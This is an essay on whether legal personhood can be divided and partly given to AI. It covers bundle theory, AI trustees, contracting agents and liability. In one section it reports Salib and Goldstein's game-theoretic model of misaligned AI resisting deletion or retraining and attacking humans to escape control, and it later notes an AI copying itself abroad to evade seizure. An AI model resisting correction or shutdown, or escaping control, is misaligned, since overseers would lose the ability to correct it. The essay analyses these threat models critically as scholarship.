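# Could legal personhood be divided and partly extended to AI?

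## What is legal personhood, and can an entity hold only part of it?

Legal personhood is the status that lets an entity own property, make contracts, go to court and answer for harm in its own name. Human beings are legal persons from birth, and lawyers call them natural persons. Artificial persons are non-human legal persons that the law creates, such as companies, universities and states. A baker who trades under her own name is one legal person. If she sets up a company to run the bakery, there are two, and the company owns the ovens, holds the lease and owes the debts of the business.

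Companies usually have limited liability, the rule that an entity's creditors can take its assets but not its owners' assets. If the bakery company fails owing $200,000 and its only assets are ovens worth $50,000, the creditors share the $50,000. They cannot take the baker's house unless she personally guaranteed the debt.

The law has long recognized statuses that fall short of full legal personhood. Under the English doctrine of coverture, a wife lost much of her separate legal existence to her husband. Slaves in the American South could not make enforceable contracts, but courts tried them for crimes and heard their appeals. A proposal to give AI systems partial personhood raises three questions that people often treat as one: whether the law can divide personhood, whether a given part of it would be useful if an AI held it, and whether an AI could be owed a part for its own sake. Legal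 theorists have worked mostly on the first.

### The traditional view

On the traditional view, a legal person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, calls this the Orthodox View and finds several versions of it. Some writers require both rights and duties, some accept either, and lawyers in continental Europe mostly require only the capacity to have them. The Czech Civil Code, for example, defines legal personhood as the capacity to have rights and obligations within the legal system (Folková 2024, *Beyond Dualism(s)*). All the versions classify anything that is not a legal person as a thing, with no category in between.

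Kurki's main objection is that the definition gives wrong results once we specify what a right is. The two leading accounts of rights are the interest theory and the will theory. On the interest theory, a creature has a right when someone else's duty serves its interests. On the will theory, having a right means controlling someone else's duty, as a creditor can by demanding or waiving payment.

Most Western countries forbid cruelty to animals, and on the interest theory those laws give animals rights. If holding rights makes an entity a legal person, then a cow is one, which hardly any lawyer believes. The will theory avoids this result because a cow cannot waive a right, but a newborn baby cannot either, and every modern legal system counts the baby as a person. Requiring duties as well as rights would also exclude babies, who cannot bear legal responsibilities. A New York court relied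 on that requirement in 2014 when it refused to extend personhood to a chimpanzee, reasoning that chimpanzees cannot bear such responsibilities.

Kurki also objects to defining legal personhood as only the capacity for rights. He gives the example of a woman, Solveig, who may own property and sign contracts, but whom anyone may legally hit or kill. She has the capacity for rights that the Czech code describes, but calling her a legal person would be odd because she lacks so much of what legal personhood normally secures.

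A defender of the traditional view can consistently reply that animals are legal persons in a thin sense, and that very little follows from this. Kurki concedes that the traditional view is simpler than his own and draws clearer boundaries. But on this reply, we learn almost nothing about an entity's legal position from being told that it is a legal person. We can also answer the practical question without settling this dispute, because a traditionalist can agree that one legal person holds thousands of rights and another holds three, while denying that anything can be *partly* a person.

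### The bundle theory

Kurki's alternative, the bundle theory, models legal personhood on ownership. Lawyers commonly describe ownership as a bundle of separate rights, such as the rights to use a thing, exclude others from it and sell it. Kurki likewise treats personhood as a cluster of separate elements, called incidents, that entities can hold in different combinations. Passive incidents protect or benefit their holder without the holder having to act, so an infant can have them all. The holder exercises or incurs active incidents by acting.

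| Incident | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of life, liberty and body | Passive | Hitting an infant violates her own right |
| Benefiting from particular agreements | Passive | A guardian makes a contract in her name |
| Owning property | Passive | She inherits a house |
| Freedom from ownership | Passive | Nobody can buy or sell her |
| Standing in court | Passive | A representative sues in her name |
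| Victim status | Passive | A criminal court recognises her as the victim |
| Capacity to suffer legal harm | Passive | Whoever injures her owes her compensation |
| Legal competence | Active | An adult signs her own lease |
| Legal responsibility | Active | An adult pays for a crash she caused |

No single incident is necessary for legal personhood. Infants are legal persons although they lack both active incidents, and so are companies, although they have no body to protect and shareholders own them. Having one incident is also not enough to make an entity a person. Some American states let owners leave money in trust for a pet, which on Kurki's reading means the pet already holds property, but it is still not a legal person. Antebellum slaves had criminal responsibility and almost no other incidents. Some cases fit neither of the traditional categories, person and thing. A medieval outlaw,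 for example, lost his rights, but nobody could own him.

As Folková points out, Kurki doesn't set a minimum number of incidents that an entity must hold to be a legal person. He says only that the incidents function together in society, so one cannot judge them entirely in isolation. This is a real weakness, because the theory gives no threshold to a judge who must decide whether a statute about "persons" covers some new entity. A legislator has an easier task, since she can grant or withhold the right to own property without settling whether the recipient is a legal person.

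The theory is also a reason not to read statutes too literally. Under a Virginia statute, delivery robots on the pavement have "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". Some writers take this as a grant of rights to machines. Kurki reads it as shorthand for applying the pedestrian rules, and notes that the same statute mentions the rights of bicycles. If a driver crushes one of these robots, its owner presumably gets the compensation. The robot has practically none of the incidents in the table.

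Personhood can also vary by who exercises the person's powers. An independent legal person manages her own affairs, while somebody else exercises some or all of a dependent legal person's powers, as happens with a child. (Kurki reserves the term "dependent legal person" for older children who have some powers of their own, and calls infants purely passive.) Under Finnish law, for example, a child is a legal person throughout but gains control over her religious membership in steps. Her custodians decide for her when she is young. From the age of twelve, nobody can change her affiliation without her written consent. From fifteen, she can join or leave a religious community herself if her custodians agree in writing, and as an adult she needs no one's permission.

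### Kurki on artificial intelligence

In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019), a chapter of his book *A Theory of Legal Personhood*, Kurki works out which legal statuses would make sense for AI under which assumptions. He takes no side on whether AI systems should be legal persons. He considers AI that can act like a human being in the relevant respects, and he distinguishes three contexts in which someone might want to give it a legal status.

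The first is the possibility that an AI matters for its own sake, as a child does. Kurki calls this ultimate value and ties it to sentience. If an AI had it, people could owe duties *to* the AI, and it could be a purely passive legal person without ever signing a contract. Protection from cruelty would not be enough to make it a legal person. Kurki imagines a Robot Welfare Act that bans gratuitous cruelty to household robots that people believe feel pain. Such robots would have rights, much as animals do, but would still be property. They would probably become legal persons if nobody could own them and the law treated an attempt to shut one down as attempted homicide. The bundle theory cannot answer the moral question of whether any AI has ultimate value.

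The usual worry about responsibility is a liability gap, a harm for which existing law makes no person answerable. Kurki concludes that punishing an AI is at least intelligible. His example is a trading system that calculates that insider dealing is profitable, even allowing for the risk of getting caught. Raising the expected penalty would change the calculation, whether or not the system deserves blame in any deeper sense. A threat to disable the system could work in the same way, because a disabled system cannot reach its goals. Kurki doubts that designers can solve the problem by building machines that never break the law, since some designers will refuse and a machine can be mistaken about what the law is. He also notes that an AI can pay compensation only if it owns something to pay with, so this kind of responsibility requires the ability to own property. He acknowledges alternative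 remedies, such as insurance and compensation schemes that pay victims without looking for fault.

In commerce, Kurki thinks an AI could hold the active incidents without being conscious. He argues that someone who signs a contract with an AI needs to be able to rely on it to adjust its later behaviour to what it signed. If it does so dependably, the other party can deal with it as though it had beliefs and intentions, whether or not it feels anything. He allows that a moral promise might require felt understanding, but thinks a legal contract does not. This seems right but incomplete, because a trading partner also wants to know who pays if the AI fails to perform, and dependable behaviour doesn't ensure that the money is there.

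Kurki therefore measures commercial status on two scales. Separateness is the degree to which the AI's assets and debts are kept separate from its owner's. Independency is the degree to which it can act without someone else supervising or cancelling what it does. A bank's trading software scores zero on both, since every trade is the bank's trade. A teenager with her own savings and a watchful father has high separateness and low independency. An AI that ran a subsidiary of the bank would have partly separate funds, but the bank could end the arrangement at any time. Kurki compares this to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master let his slave trade with and could take back at will. He regards this AI as an extension of the bank's personhood. In his view, an AI would be a legal person only if it had irrevocable control of a company and no owner behind it. He adds that if such an AI used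 the company for purposes that harm everyone, the legal system would probably be making a moral error in protecting it.

Kurki's own theory holds that rights serve interests, so he has to explain how an AI with no interests of its own could be owed $5,000 on a contract. He gives the example of a foundation set up to preserve an old manuscript. Board members who don't care about the manuscript can still hold claims on the foundation's behalf, because the founders' purpose supplies the interest. An AI that administered the foundation could hold claims in the same way, and would lose them when a newer system replaced it.

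### Conditions, consequences and reasons

Kurki's incidents describe what a status contains. *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI* (Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor, 2021) focuses more on what connects those contents. It treats personality (its word for personhood) as a link between two sets of rules. One set gives the conditions for the status, such as being born human, and the other gives its consequences, such as being able to make contracts. The concept saves lawyers from writing out the link each time. For example, a rule that whoever wrongfully harms another must pay compensation implicitly applies only if both are persons.

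Described this way, personality could attach to nearly anything, since a legislator can write any condition she likes. So Novelli and colleagues add the reasons behind the rules, which explain why these consequences are tied to those conditions. The reasons include dignity and the capacity to act for human beings, and are mostly economic for companies. They can also differ between branches of law, so an entity might have a good claim to be a person in medical law but none in criminal law.

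The Bologna framework adds to the bundle theory by requiring a legislator to give a reason for each status she grants. A list of incidents shows that owning property can be separated from criminal responsibility, but not which of the two to grant. The legislator must still weigh the reasons herself, and the three scholars decline to say which AI systems, if any, qualify.

Novelli and colleagues also propose a halfway stage called legal subjectivity, which an entity has if it holds, or can acquire, at least one right or duty. Italian courts have used the idea for unborn children, who are not natural persons under the Civil Code but whose injuries can still give rise to damages. Novelli and colleagues suggest that lawmakers might recognise certain AI systems in this limited way while still debating whether to go further. In their view, the move to full personality would be under way once the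 law capped users' liability, for both harm and contracts, at the resources they had committed to the system.

The Bologna scholars' disagreement with Kurki is partly about terminology. Their minimal notion of a person in law is the traditional definition, which Kurki rejects as a definition of personhood. He calls an entity with some rights or duties and no more a legal subject. They also differ in substance about limits. Kurki separates the question of "which entities can be legal persons" from which ones should be, and he thinks a legislator's declaration that something is a legal person does not always succeed in making it one. The Bologna scholars emphasize the reasons for conferring a status and how those reasons vary between settings.

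### A company, a ship and a river

The company is the most informative test case in existing law. It owns property, makes contracts, sues, and pays for the harm it does, though directors and employees perform all these acts on its behalf. It cannot marry, and in Europe it typically has no human rights, although American courts have given corporations some constitutional ones. Kurki counts companies as central cases of legal personhood because they hold most of its incidents. He makes an exception for the one-person company, which he sees as a second legal name for its owner.

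A ship has far less. In maritime law, a claimant can often sue the vessel itself. A court officer arrests it in port, and the court can sell it to pay the claim if the owner does not provide payment or security. The owner defends the claim through lawyers. The ship therefore has only something like the burden of answering for harm. It cannot own cargo, sign a charter or sue anybody, and it remains property throughout. Modern lawyers generally explain the procedure as a way to get relief when the defendant is out of reach. Under the bundle theory, a ship is no more a person than the Virginia robot is, but it shows how far a legal system can detach a single consequence of personhood from the rest.

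The Whanganui River in New Zealand is the reverse case, because it has a broad legal status but cannot act for itself. In 2017 parliament declared the river, under the name Te Awa Tupua, a legal person with all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of one. It can own property, and the Crown's parts of the riverbed passed to it. At least on the face of the statute, the river depends wholly on two human guardians, together known as Te Pou Tupua, to act and speak in its name. The iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river nominate one guardian and the Crown nominates the other.

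Kurki doubts that the river is a person. He holds that a body of water has no ultimate value and so cannot be owed anything, whatever a legislature declares. In his view, the valid part of the arrangement is a named set of rights and duties that people administer. He grants that someone who accepts the Māori understanding of the river as a living and spiritual whole, which is written into the Act, would see the matter differently. Either way, the guardians can go to court and manage the riverbed, so his doubt has little effect on the practical lesson that separate incidents can go to very different holders, and that people can exercise them where the holder cannot. German lawyers have a term, *Teilrechtsfähigkeit* or partial legal capacity, for a status limited to what one function needs.

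Each of these legal forms serves a particular purpose. Companies let people pool money and trade under one name. Ship arrest protects creditors when a ship's owner is on the other side of the world, and the Whanganui statute settled a long dispute between the river's people and the Crown. The existence of these forms is not a reason to grant AI any part of legal personhood, and anyone who wants to use one of them for AI has to say what problem it would solve.

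### What American courts ask for

The precedents look less encouraging in the one systematic count of American cases. In *Artificially Intelligent Persons* (*Houston Law Review*), Banteka (2021) searched court decisions from 1809 onward for the grounds on which judges had treated artificial entities as legal persons. She excluded disputes about fetuses, where courts use different criteria, which left 53 federal and state cases. From the reasoning in these cases, she identified 32 distinct conditions and counted how often each came up.

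Courts most often looked for a basis in statute, which appeared in 47 per cent of cases. The entity's right to sue and be sued appeared in 40 per cent, and personhood that a court found implicit in a statute appeared in 15 per cent. Autonomy, which many advocates of AI personhood treat as central, appeared in one case (2 per cent), and intelligence and awareness almost never appeared. Some courts, mostly state courts and federal trial courts, also looked for an entity made up of individuals, and an AI is not made up of people as a company is. Banteka concludes that the case law does not support legal personhood for AI and prevents courts from conferring it themselves, and that legislators should hesitate too.

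Banteka's numbers support the point about courts better than the point about legislators. The numbers are small. The condition that an entity consist of individuals came up in a quarter of the lower state court cases, which means three out of twelve. They also count only mentions of a condition, not how much it mattered to the result. Some of the conditions are circular, as Banteka says, since courts infer that an entity is a person from its right to sue, which personhood is supposed to confer. An American judge who wanted to declare an AI a legal person because it is autonomous would find almost nothing to cite. A legislature could make an AI a legal person by passing a statute, which is the ground that courts accept most often.

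## Which parts of personhood have been proposed for AI, and what would they do?

The proposals range from letting an AI manage someone else's money to forbidding anyone to own an AI. Solum (1992) covers both ends of this range in an early article, *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, asking whether an AI could serve as a trustee and whether it could claim rights under the United States Constitution. A trustee holds legal title to property and manages it for a beneficiary on terms set by the settlor, who created the trust.

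### An AI as trustee

Solum imagines software taking over a trustee's work in three stages. At first, a program places investment orders, pays the beneficiaries and files the tax return, while a human trustee makes the final decisions. Then people setting up trusts begin to require the human to follow the program's investment advice, because trusts do worse when humans overrule it. The human now looks after thousands of trusts and does little more than sign documents. In the third stage, someone setting up a trust wants to name the program itself as trustee, which would save the human's fee and remove the risk that the human steals the money. The program would then need at least the legal capacity to hold title to property and to sue and be sued over it.

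A trustee who invests carelessly must repay the loss, but a program has no money of its own. Solum replies that the AI could buy liability insurance to compensate the beneficiary, perhaps more cheaply than a human trustee could. But insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing, and nobody can jail a program. Solum answers that the program he has in mind cannot steal, so there is nothing to deter. He admits that the case is less clear if punishment is also about what the offender deserves. In a footnote, he allows that a more capable AI might commit crimes on its own initiative, for example by trading on inside information from other AIs. His reply therefore works for carelessness and for programs too limited to be dishonest, but not for an AI that can plan ways around its instructions.

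A second objection is that a trustee needs judgment. Solum gives the example of a trust whose terms require the trustee to buy bonds of the Imperial Russian government. After the revolution, a court would order a human trustee to stop, but a program might keep buying them at low prices. It might also be unable to judge when to settle a lawsuit. The law he describes has no category of trustee for simple trusts only, so an AI would have to be able to handle complicated ones too. He considers creating a limited category for AI, provided that a human can step in when something unexpected happens.

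One could object that the backup human is the real trustee. Solum compares this to a settlor who appoints a friend as trustee, on the understanding that someone else will take over if there is litigation. If nobody ever sues, we would not say that this unnamed replacement was the trustee all along.

### An AI claiming constitutional rights

In Solum's second thought experiment, an AI sues its owner, arguing that nobody may own it because the Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery. The AI is claiming, for its own sake, one of Kurki's passive incidents, freedom from ownership. Solum points out that some constitutional rights could be given to AIs purely for human benefit. For example, if free speech is protected because it gives listeners useful information, the speaker's inner life doesn't matter. He sets such cases aside as too easy.

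Most of the objections Solum considers are that an AI would lack something essential, such as consciousness, feelings or free will. He agrees that consciousness matters, because an entity that is not aware of itself cannot experience its life as good or bad. There seems to be no reason to protect such a life for its own sake. But he doesn't think anyone knows enough to rule out a conscious computer. In his imagined trial, the AI testifies that it is conscious and the owner's lawyer replies that it only behaves as if it were. Solum thinks behaviour could settle this only if combined with a well-confirmed theory of how minds produce consciousness. Scientists still have no such theory, so a court today would have only the AI's behaviour as evidence.

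He also considers the argument that people own what they make. He concludes that it adds nothing, because parents make their children and don't own them. If an AI is entitled to be treated as a person, nobody should own it, however it came into existence.

Solum thinks an AI's legal eligibility to serve as a trustee should depend only on whether it can do the job. Most later proposals take the same approach and leave consciousness aside.

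### Software that makes contracts

Some programs buy and sell things without a human reviewing each deal. If the law treats such a program as a tool, like a telephone, its operator must honour every contract it makes. In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), the philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White argue that agency law, which governs people who make contracts for others, often divides the risk better. Under agency law, the person who appoints an agent, called the principal, must honour contracts within the agent's authority. The principal must also honour a contract outside that authority if the principal's own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe the agent had it. A seller who should have noticed that something was wrong can't hold the principal to such a contract.

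The program would thus gain a single active incident, the power to bind someone else, and would own nothing. This is a weakness because a seller who deals with an unauthorised human agent can usually sue the agent, but would recover nothing by suing a program without assets. Chopra and White therefore also consider making the program a dependent legal person, with its own property and debts. Mocanu (2022) notes in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* that they regard personhood for AI as "a matter of decision rather than discovery".

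In *The Laws of Robots* (2013) and later work, the Italian legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo proposes intermediate statuses that separate accountability in business from full personhood. A robot could then be held accountable for its contracts without acquiring constitutional rights. His model is the Roman *peculium*, which Kurki also uses as a comparison. This was a fund that a slave could trade with but that formally belonged to the master. Someone who had traded with the slave could sue the master for up to the fund's value. The master owed more only in special cases, such as when he had ordered the transaction or profited from it.

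Pagallo suggests a digital version, in which a robot's owner would set aside a known sum and the robot's trading partners could claim no more than that. People could then use robots in business without risking everything they have, and their partners would know how much money backed a deal. The weakness is that an owner might set aside too little.

### Partial legal capacity

Jan-Erik Schirmer and Gunther Teubner have drawn on the German idea of partial legal capacity. Schirmer regards AI systems as sophisticated servants and would treat them as legal subjects only as far as their role as servants requires. Teubner focuses on software agents that conclude contracts. On his account, such an agent can make a legally effective declaration itself rather than merely pass on its operator's.

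Mocanu recounts that German legal writers defined partial legal capacity in the 1930s as the status of a human being or association that has legal capacity only where specific rules grant it. Lawyers then used a distorted version of the idea to strip Jewish people of their rights. The idea survived because courts applied it to unborn children and to companies that their founders were still setting up. Such a company may need to rent an office before it is registered. German law treats it as an entity of its own kind and applies the ordinary company rules to it, except those that presuppose registration.

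An entity with partial legal capacity starts with no legal powers and gains them one at a time, each justified by the entity's function. Under Schirmer's proposal to give AI this status, legislators would therefore not have to explain why an AI that can sign a contract lacks a worker's rights or constitutional rights, as they would if they granted full personhood and then withheld those rights.

Mocanu argues that partial legal capacity is, in Kurki's terms, personhood with a smaller bundle of incidents. She thinks the German status makes sense for AI only if we accept something like the bundle theory. But she finds the image of a bundle misleading because it suggests a random collection. She prefers a gradient, on which the kind of incident matters as well as the number. This is a reasonable refinement, but it doesn't supply the threshold that Kurki's theory lacks.

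Function is also a weak limit in practice. Mocanu observes that companies state their purposes so broadly that hardly anyone can challenge an act for falling outside them. She suggests registers that record what each AI system is for. That could work for a program that only buys spare parts, but a general-purpose model can draft leases and trade shares, so the register would have to describe each use separately.

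### Who pays for a mistake?

An invented example shows what these statuses would change. A firm gives an AI purchasing agent a fund of 10,000 euros, and the agent mistakenly orders machine parts for 25,000 euros. The seller has no reason to suspect a mistake and makes the parts to order, but they turn out to be useless to everyone. The details would vary between countries, but the losses would fall roughly as follows.

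| How the law treats the purchasing agent | The firm loses | The seller loses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tool | €25,000 | €0 |
| Agent with authority up to €10,000, where the firm made the seller think it could spend more | €25,000 | €0 |
| Agent with authority up to €10,000, where the seller knew the limit | €0 | €25,000 |
| Dependent person with its own fund | €10,000 | €15,000 |

If the AI is a tool, its order counts as the firm's order. If it is an agent with limited authority, the result depends on what the seller knew or could reasonably believe. A seller who knew the limit has no contract with the firm, unless the firm approves the order afterwards. The seller cannot recover from the AI either, because the fund belongs to the firm.

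If the AI is a dependent person, it is the buyer. It owes 25,000 euros but has only 10,000. The firm loses the money it put into the fund and owes nothing more. With a *peculium*, the figures would be the same, but the AI would not be a person. The firm would remain the debtor, with its liability capped at 10,000 euros. The difference would matter if the firm went bankrupt, because its other creditors could claim a fund that still belonged to the firm, but not one that belonged to the AI.

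None of these statuses eliminates the loss. A careful seller who knew the AI was a separate person would ask to see the fund first or want payment in advance.

### Rights that are meant to prevent a conflict

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want to give AI a larger set of private rights for a very different reason: they hope to prevent a violent conflict between humans and AI. They have in mind misaligned AI systems, meaning ones whose goals conflict with human goals, that can plan strategically. These systems are powerful enough to have some chance of escaping human control, but not powerful enough to be sure of winning a fight. The argument does not depend on whether they are conscious.

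Under present law, an AI is its company's property, and the company may delete or retrain it. If an AI shares 40 per cent of the company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The AI cannot pursue its goals once it is deleted, so it has a reason to resist. If it resists, governments and other people will probably help the company.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can either attack the other or ignore it. Attacking means trying to disable the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. Higher numbers mean better outcomes.

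| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. It does better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects humans to destroy it if they can.

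A right not to be deleted could give an AI a reason to obey rather than fight, but this depends heavily on the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein model a law under which humans may still make the AI work for them but must treat it less badly. An AI that obeys then gets 1,500, compared with 1,000 from fighting, and humans get 3,500. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right would work. Humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 of that to make obedience worthwhile, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they get from peace. The AI also has a reason to distrust the promise, because everything it gains from such a right comes at human expense.

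Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI make contracts, own property and sue people who wrongfully damage it or its property. Humans and AI could then make ordinary deals, in which an AI designs a vaccine, for example, and gets computing time for its own projects in return. The AI would need property rights because otherwise anyone could confiscate its earnings, and the right to sue because otherwise people could threaten to destroy it if it refused their terms. Humans and AI could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, since a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. Under this proposal, AI probably would not need voting rights.

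In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep trading until one of them attacks. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001, more than a successful attack would have brought. Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between human groups. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today.

### When would trade fail to keep the peace?

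The figure of 1,667 trades holds only if both sides value distant gains as much as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would, in general, only increase the number of trades needed, but if future gains are discounted enough, no number of trades is sufficient. Suppose each trade is worth a fixed fraction *d* of the one before it. Trading forever is then worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, a side that values next year's gains at less than about four-fifths of today's would do better to attack, however long the trading could last. The payoffs are only illustrative, and larger or more frequent trades would lower this threshold. But fear that trade will soon end has the same effect as impatience, because it also makes future gains worth less.

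The model also leaves a problem of trust. Even with contract rights, an AI that expects humans to attack gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by continuing to trade, so mutual attack remains a stable outcome alongside trade. Peace requires each side to expect the other to keep trading. Salib and Goldstein reply that humans' promise is credible because humans would lose the gains from trade if they broke it. They add that law coordinates the expectations of millions of people, even where it cannot force anyone to comply.

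This is a good reply if "humans" are a single player, as they are in the model. But an AI company would lose control of a valuable product, while most of the benefits of peace would go to everybody else. It would therefore have a strong reason to lobby for repeal, and an AI could foresee that.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails if AI becomes so capable that humans have nothing left to offer it, because the AI would then do better by seizing human resources. They think this point may be further off than people expect, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour may be faster at tax returns than her accountant, who charges $300 to prepare hers. But if the return would take her half an hour, doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires the accountant. In the same way, an AI that is better than people at everything might still pay them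 for some work, to free itself for more valuable tasks.

Comparative advantage shows that some trade can benefit both sides, but the AI could still gain more by taking land, energy and computers by force. If each trade were worth 0.03 to the AI instead of 3, it would need 166,667 trades to match a successful attack. Evidence from human history is also of limited help, because neither side in those cases could replace the other's workers with copies of itself.

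A related worry is that an AI would use its earnings to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein respond that, on average, the rights do more good than harm in cases where they have any effect. They also argue that an AI with property has something to lose, so fines can deter it. This is an advantage over protection from deletion alone, but only as long as courts can collect the fines.

### A charter for an AI without an owner

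The AI in Salib and Goldstein's game begins as a company's property. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, are particularly concerned with AI that has no owner, or none that anyone can find. They imagine a system that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone.

Their solution borrows from the arrest of ships. A court could give judgment against the AI itself, seize its operating funds and even "arrest" its software. For this to work, the AI needs what they call an address, a stable identity through which people can find it and hold it to its obligations. A public register or a cryptographic identity could provide one. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, also see personhood as a bundle, as Kurki does, but they put more emphasis on how freely a community can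 separate its parts. For example, an AI could be subject to sanctions without having a vote, and could make contracts without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

One package they describe is the "Chartered Autonomous Entity". It would have three rights:

- to continue existing indefinitely
- to own property
- to make contracts

It would also have four duties:

- to keep to the mandate in its charter
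- to be transparent
- to avoid systemic harm
- to maintain itself

This goes beyond Salib and Goldstein's basic package in making continued existence a right of its own, and it attaches duties from the start.

A court officer can hold a ship in port, but an AI could copy itself and run on machines in several countries, so seizing one copy would not stop the others. An AI that someone released anonymously is also unlikely to be on the register. The charter would be easiest to enforce against AI systems whose makers cooperate, and in those cases there is usually already a person or company to sue.

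## Why do critics refuse even a partial status?

Few critics of AI personhood claim that it is legally impossible. Some think companies would abuse it, and others think existing law already makes it unnecessary. A third group argues from the nature of persons that nobody can owe a machine what we owe a human being.

### Who would answer for the harm?

The accountability objection took its standard form in 2017, shortly after the European Parliament suggested creating "electronic persons". The critics who made it agree with the bundle theory that legal personality is divisible and that a state could confer parts of it on a machine, but they object to the likely results. In their view, the law exists mainly to serve the people it already recognises, so a legislator should ask of each right or duty whether those people would be better off if an AI held it.

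Critics expect that people would use AI persons as liability shields. Suppose a haulage company assigns its most dangerous loads to an AI that is a separate legal person and owns almost nothing. If a tanker explodes, the victims have a claim against the AI, and the company keeps its money. Courts can sometimes make the people who control an artificial person pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. But they rarely do so, and they may find no rule that allows it for a new kind of person.

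That happened with the International Tin Council, an organisation that several states had set up and used to hold up the price of tin by buying it. The Council borrowed heavily, and when the price collapsed in 1985, it could not pay its debts. English law had given it the legal capacities of a company without specifying whether its members had to cover its losses. The creditors sued the member states, but the House of Lords rejected their claims in 1989. Their contracts were with the Council, and the judges found no rule in English or international law that made the states liable for its debts.

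The same critics also fear AI persons that nobody can effectively sue. A company has people who can defend a lawsuit and whom a court can sometimes hold responsible. An AI that runs without human direction might have no such people, and its account could be empty by the time of the judgment. Having money does not guarantee accountability either. The International Court of Justice recognised the United Nations as a legal person in 1949 but took about fifty years to confirm that the UN must answer for its own breaches, and there is still no reliable way to sue the UN.

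A legislature could avoid the Tin Council's problem by making the owner pay whatever the AI cannot. The status would then be harmless, but it would lose most of its appeal to owners. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (Chesterman, 2020) acknowledges that companies create a similar risk. The law accepts that risk because limited liability encourages investment, and it requires companies to warn their trading partners with a label such as "Ltd". A label does not protect a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot, so the objection is much stronger for accidents than for contracts.

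Companies already look for ways to avoid liability. When a mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, who had talked to its chatbot for months, the company argued that the chatbot's words were speech that users had a constitutional right to receive, and that the law on defective products did not apply because it offered a service. Neither argument required the chatbot to be a person, and a federal judge in Florida accepted neither in May 2025, as the security expert Bruce Schneier recounts in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (2026). The lawyer John Ehrett, in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026), expects personhood to make such cases harder still, partly because a court would have to decide whether the responsible entity was the chatbot or the model behind it. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale, in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically,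 Ethically, and Legally* (2024), think that corporate rights are the closest precedent for robot rights and that they have mostly strengthened capital against workers, consumers and voters.

### Cheap persons and shared defects

Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) presents an economic model of the liability problem by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank. Zucca treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and asks when owners and developers would still have enough reason to take care.

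Creating one more AI person would cost almost nothing, so an owner could split a business among many of them. Requiring each to hold a minimum amount of capital does not solve this. In a hypothetical case, a firm runs 1,000 delivery robots and sets aside €5 million for accidents. One robot causes an injury that costs €2 million. There is no insurance, and the victim can claim only from the AI person that ran the robot.

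| AI persons the firm creates | Capital in each | The victim receives | The victim loses |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | €5,000,000 | €2,000,000 | €0 |
| 10 | €500,000 | €500,000 | €1,500,000 |
| 100 | €50,000 | €50,000 | €1,950,000 |

The firm sets aside the same total whatever minimum the law sets. If the law requires €50,000 per AI person, the firm can afford 100 of them. If the minimum rises tenfold, it can afford only ten, and the victim still bears three-quarters of her loss.

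Compulsory insurance is the obvious reply, but it works best when accidents are independent, and many AI persons would run on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 AI persons, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of causing €1 million of harm. It should expect about ten claims a year. If the accidents are independent, €20 million will cover a year's claims in all but one or two years in a thousand. If they all come from a single defect that has a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a given year, the average yearly cost is the same, but when the defect appears it causes 1,000 claims, and €20 million covers 2 per cent of them.

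Insurance regulators often require insurers to hold enough capital to survive 99.5 per cent of years. A shared defect with a one in 500 chance of appearing falls outside that standard, so an insurer could meet it without holding any money for the defect. Zucca finds that such rules can leave almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures.

The model's developer is best placed to prevent a shared defect, but on his account it now bears only a small fraction of the harm its defects cause. He calculates that the developer would have to bear nearly all of the loss that the AI persons' owners cannot pay, or the full harm if nobody can observe how carefully it works. For comparison, banks that bundle loans and sell them to investors must keep at least 5 per cent of the risk.

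Zucca does not conclude that lawmakers should refuse AI personhood. He would let victims claim against all the AI persons under common control, which in the example would give them access to the whole €5 million. He would also make developers liable for defects and require them to hold capital to cover that liability. These remedies look sound, but a legislature could impose developer liability without making any AI a person, which strengthens the suspicion that the status is unnecessary.

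### Does the law need it?

Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, distinguishes two kinds of reason for making something a legal person. Companies are persons for instrumental reasons, because the status is useful, while human beings are persons for inherent reasons, because they deserve it. He thinks advocates of AI personhood often mix the two, arguing from companies while imagining machines that resemble people. He concluded in 2020 that most legal systems could create a status for AI, but that nobody had shown they should.

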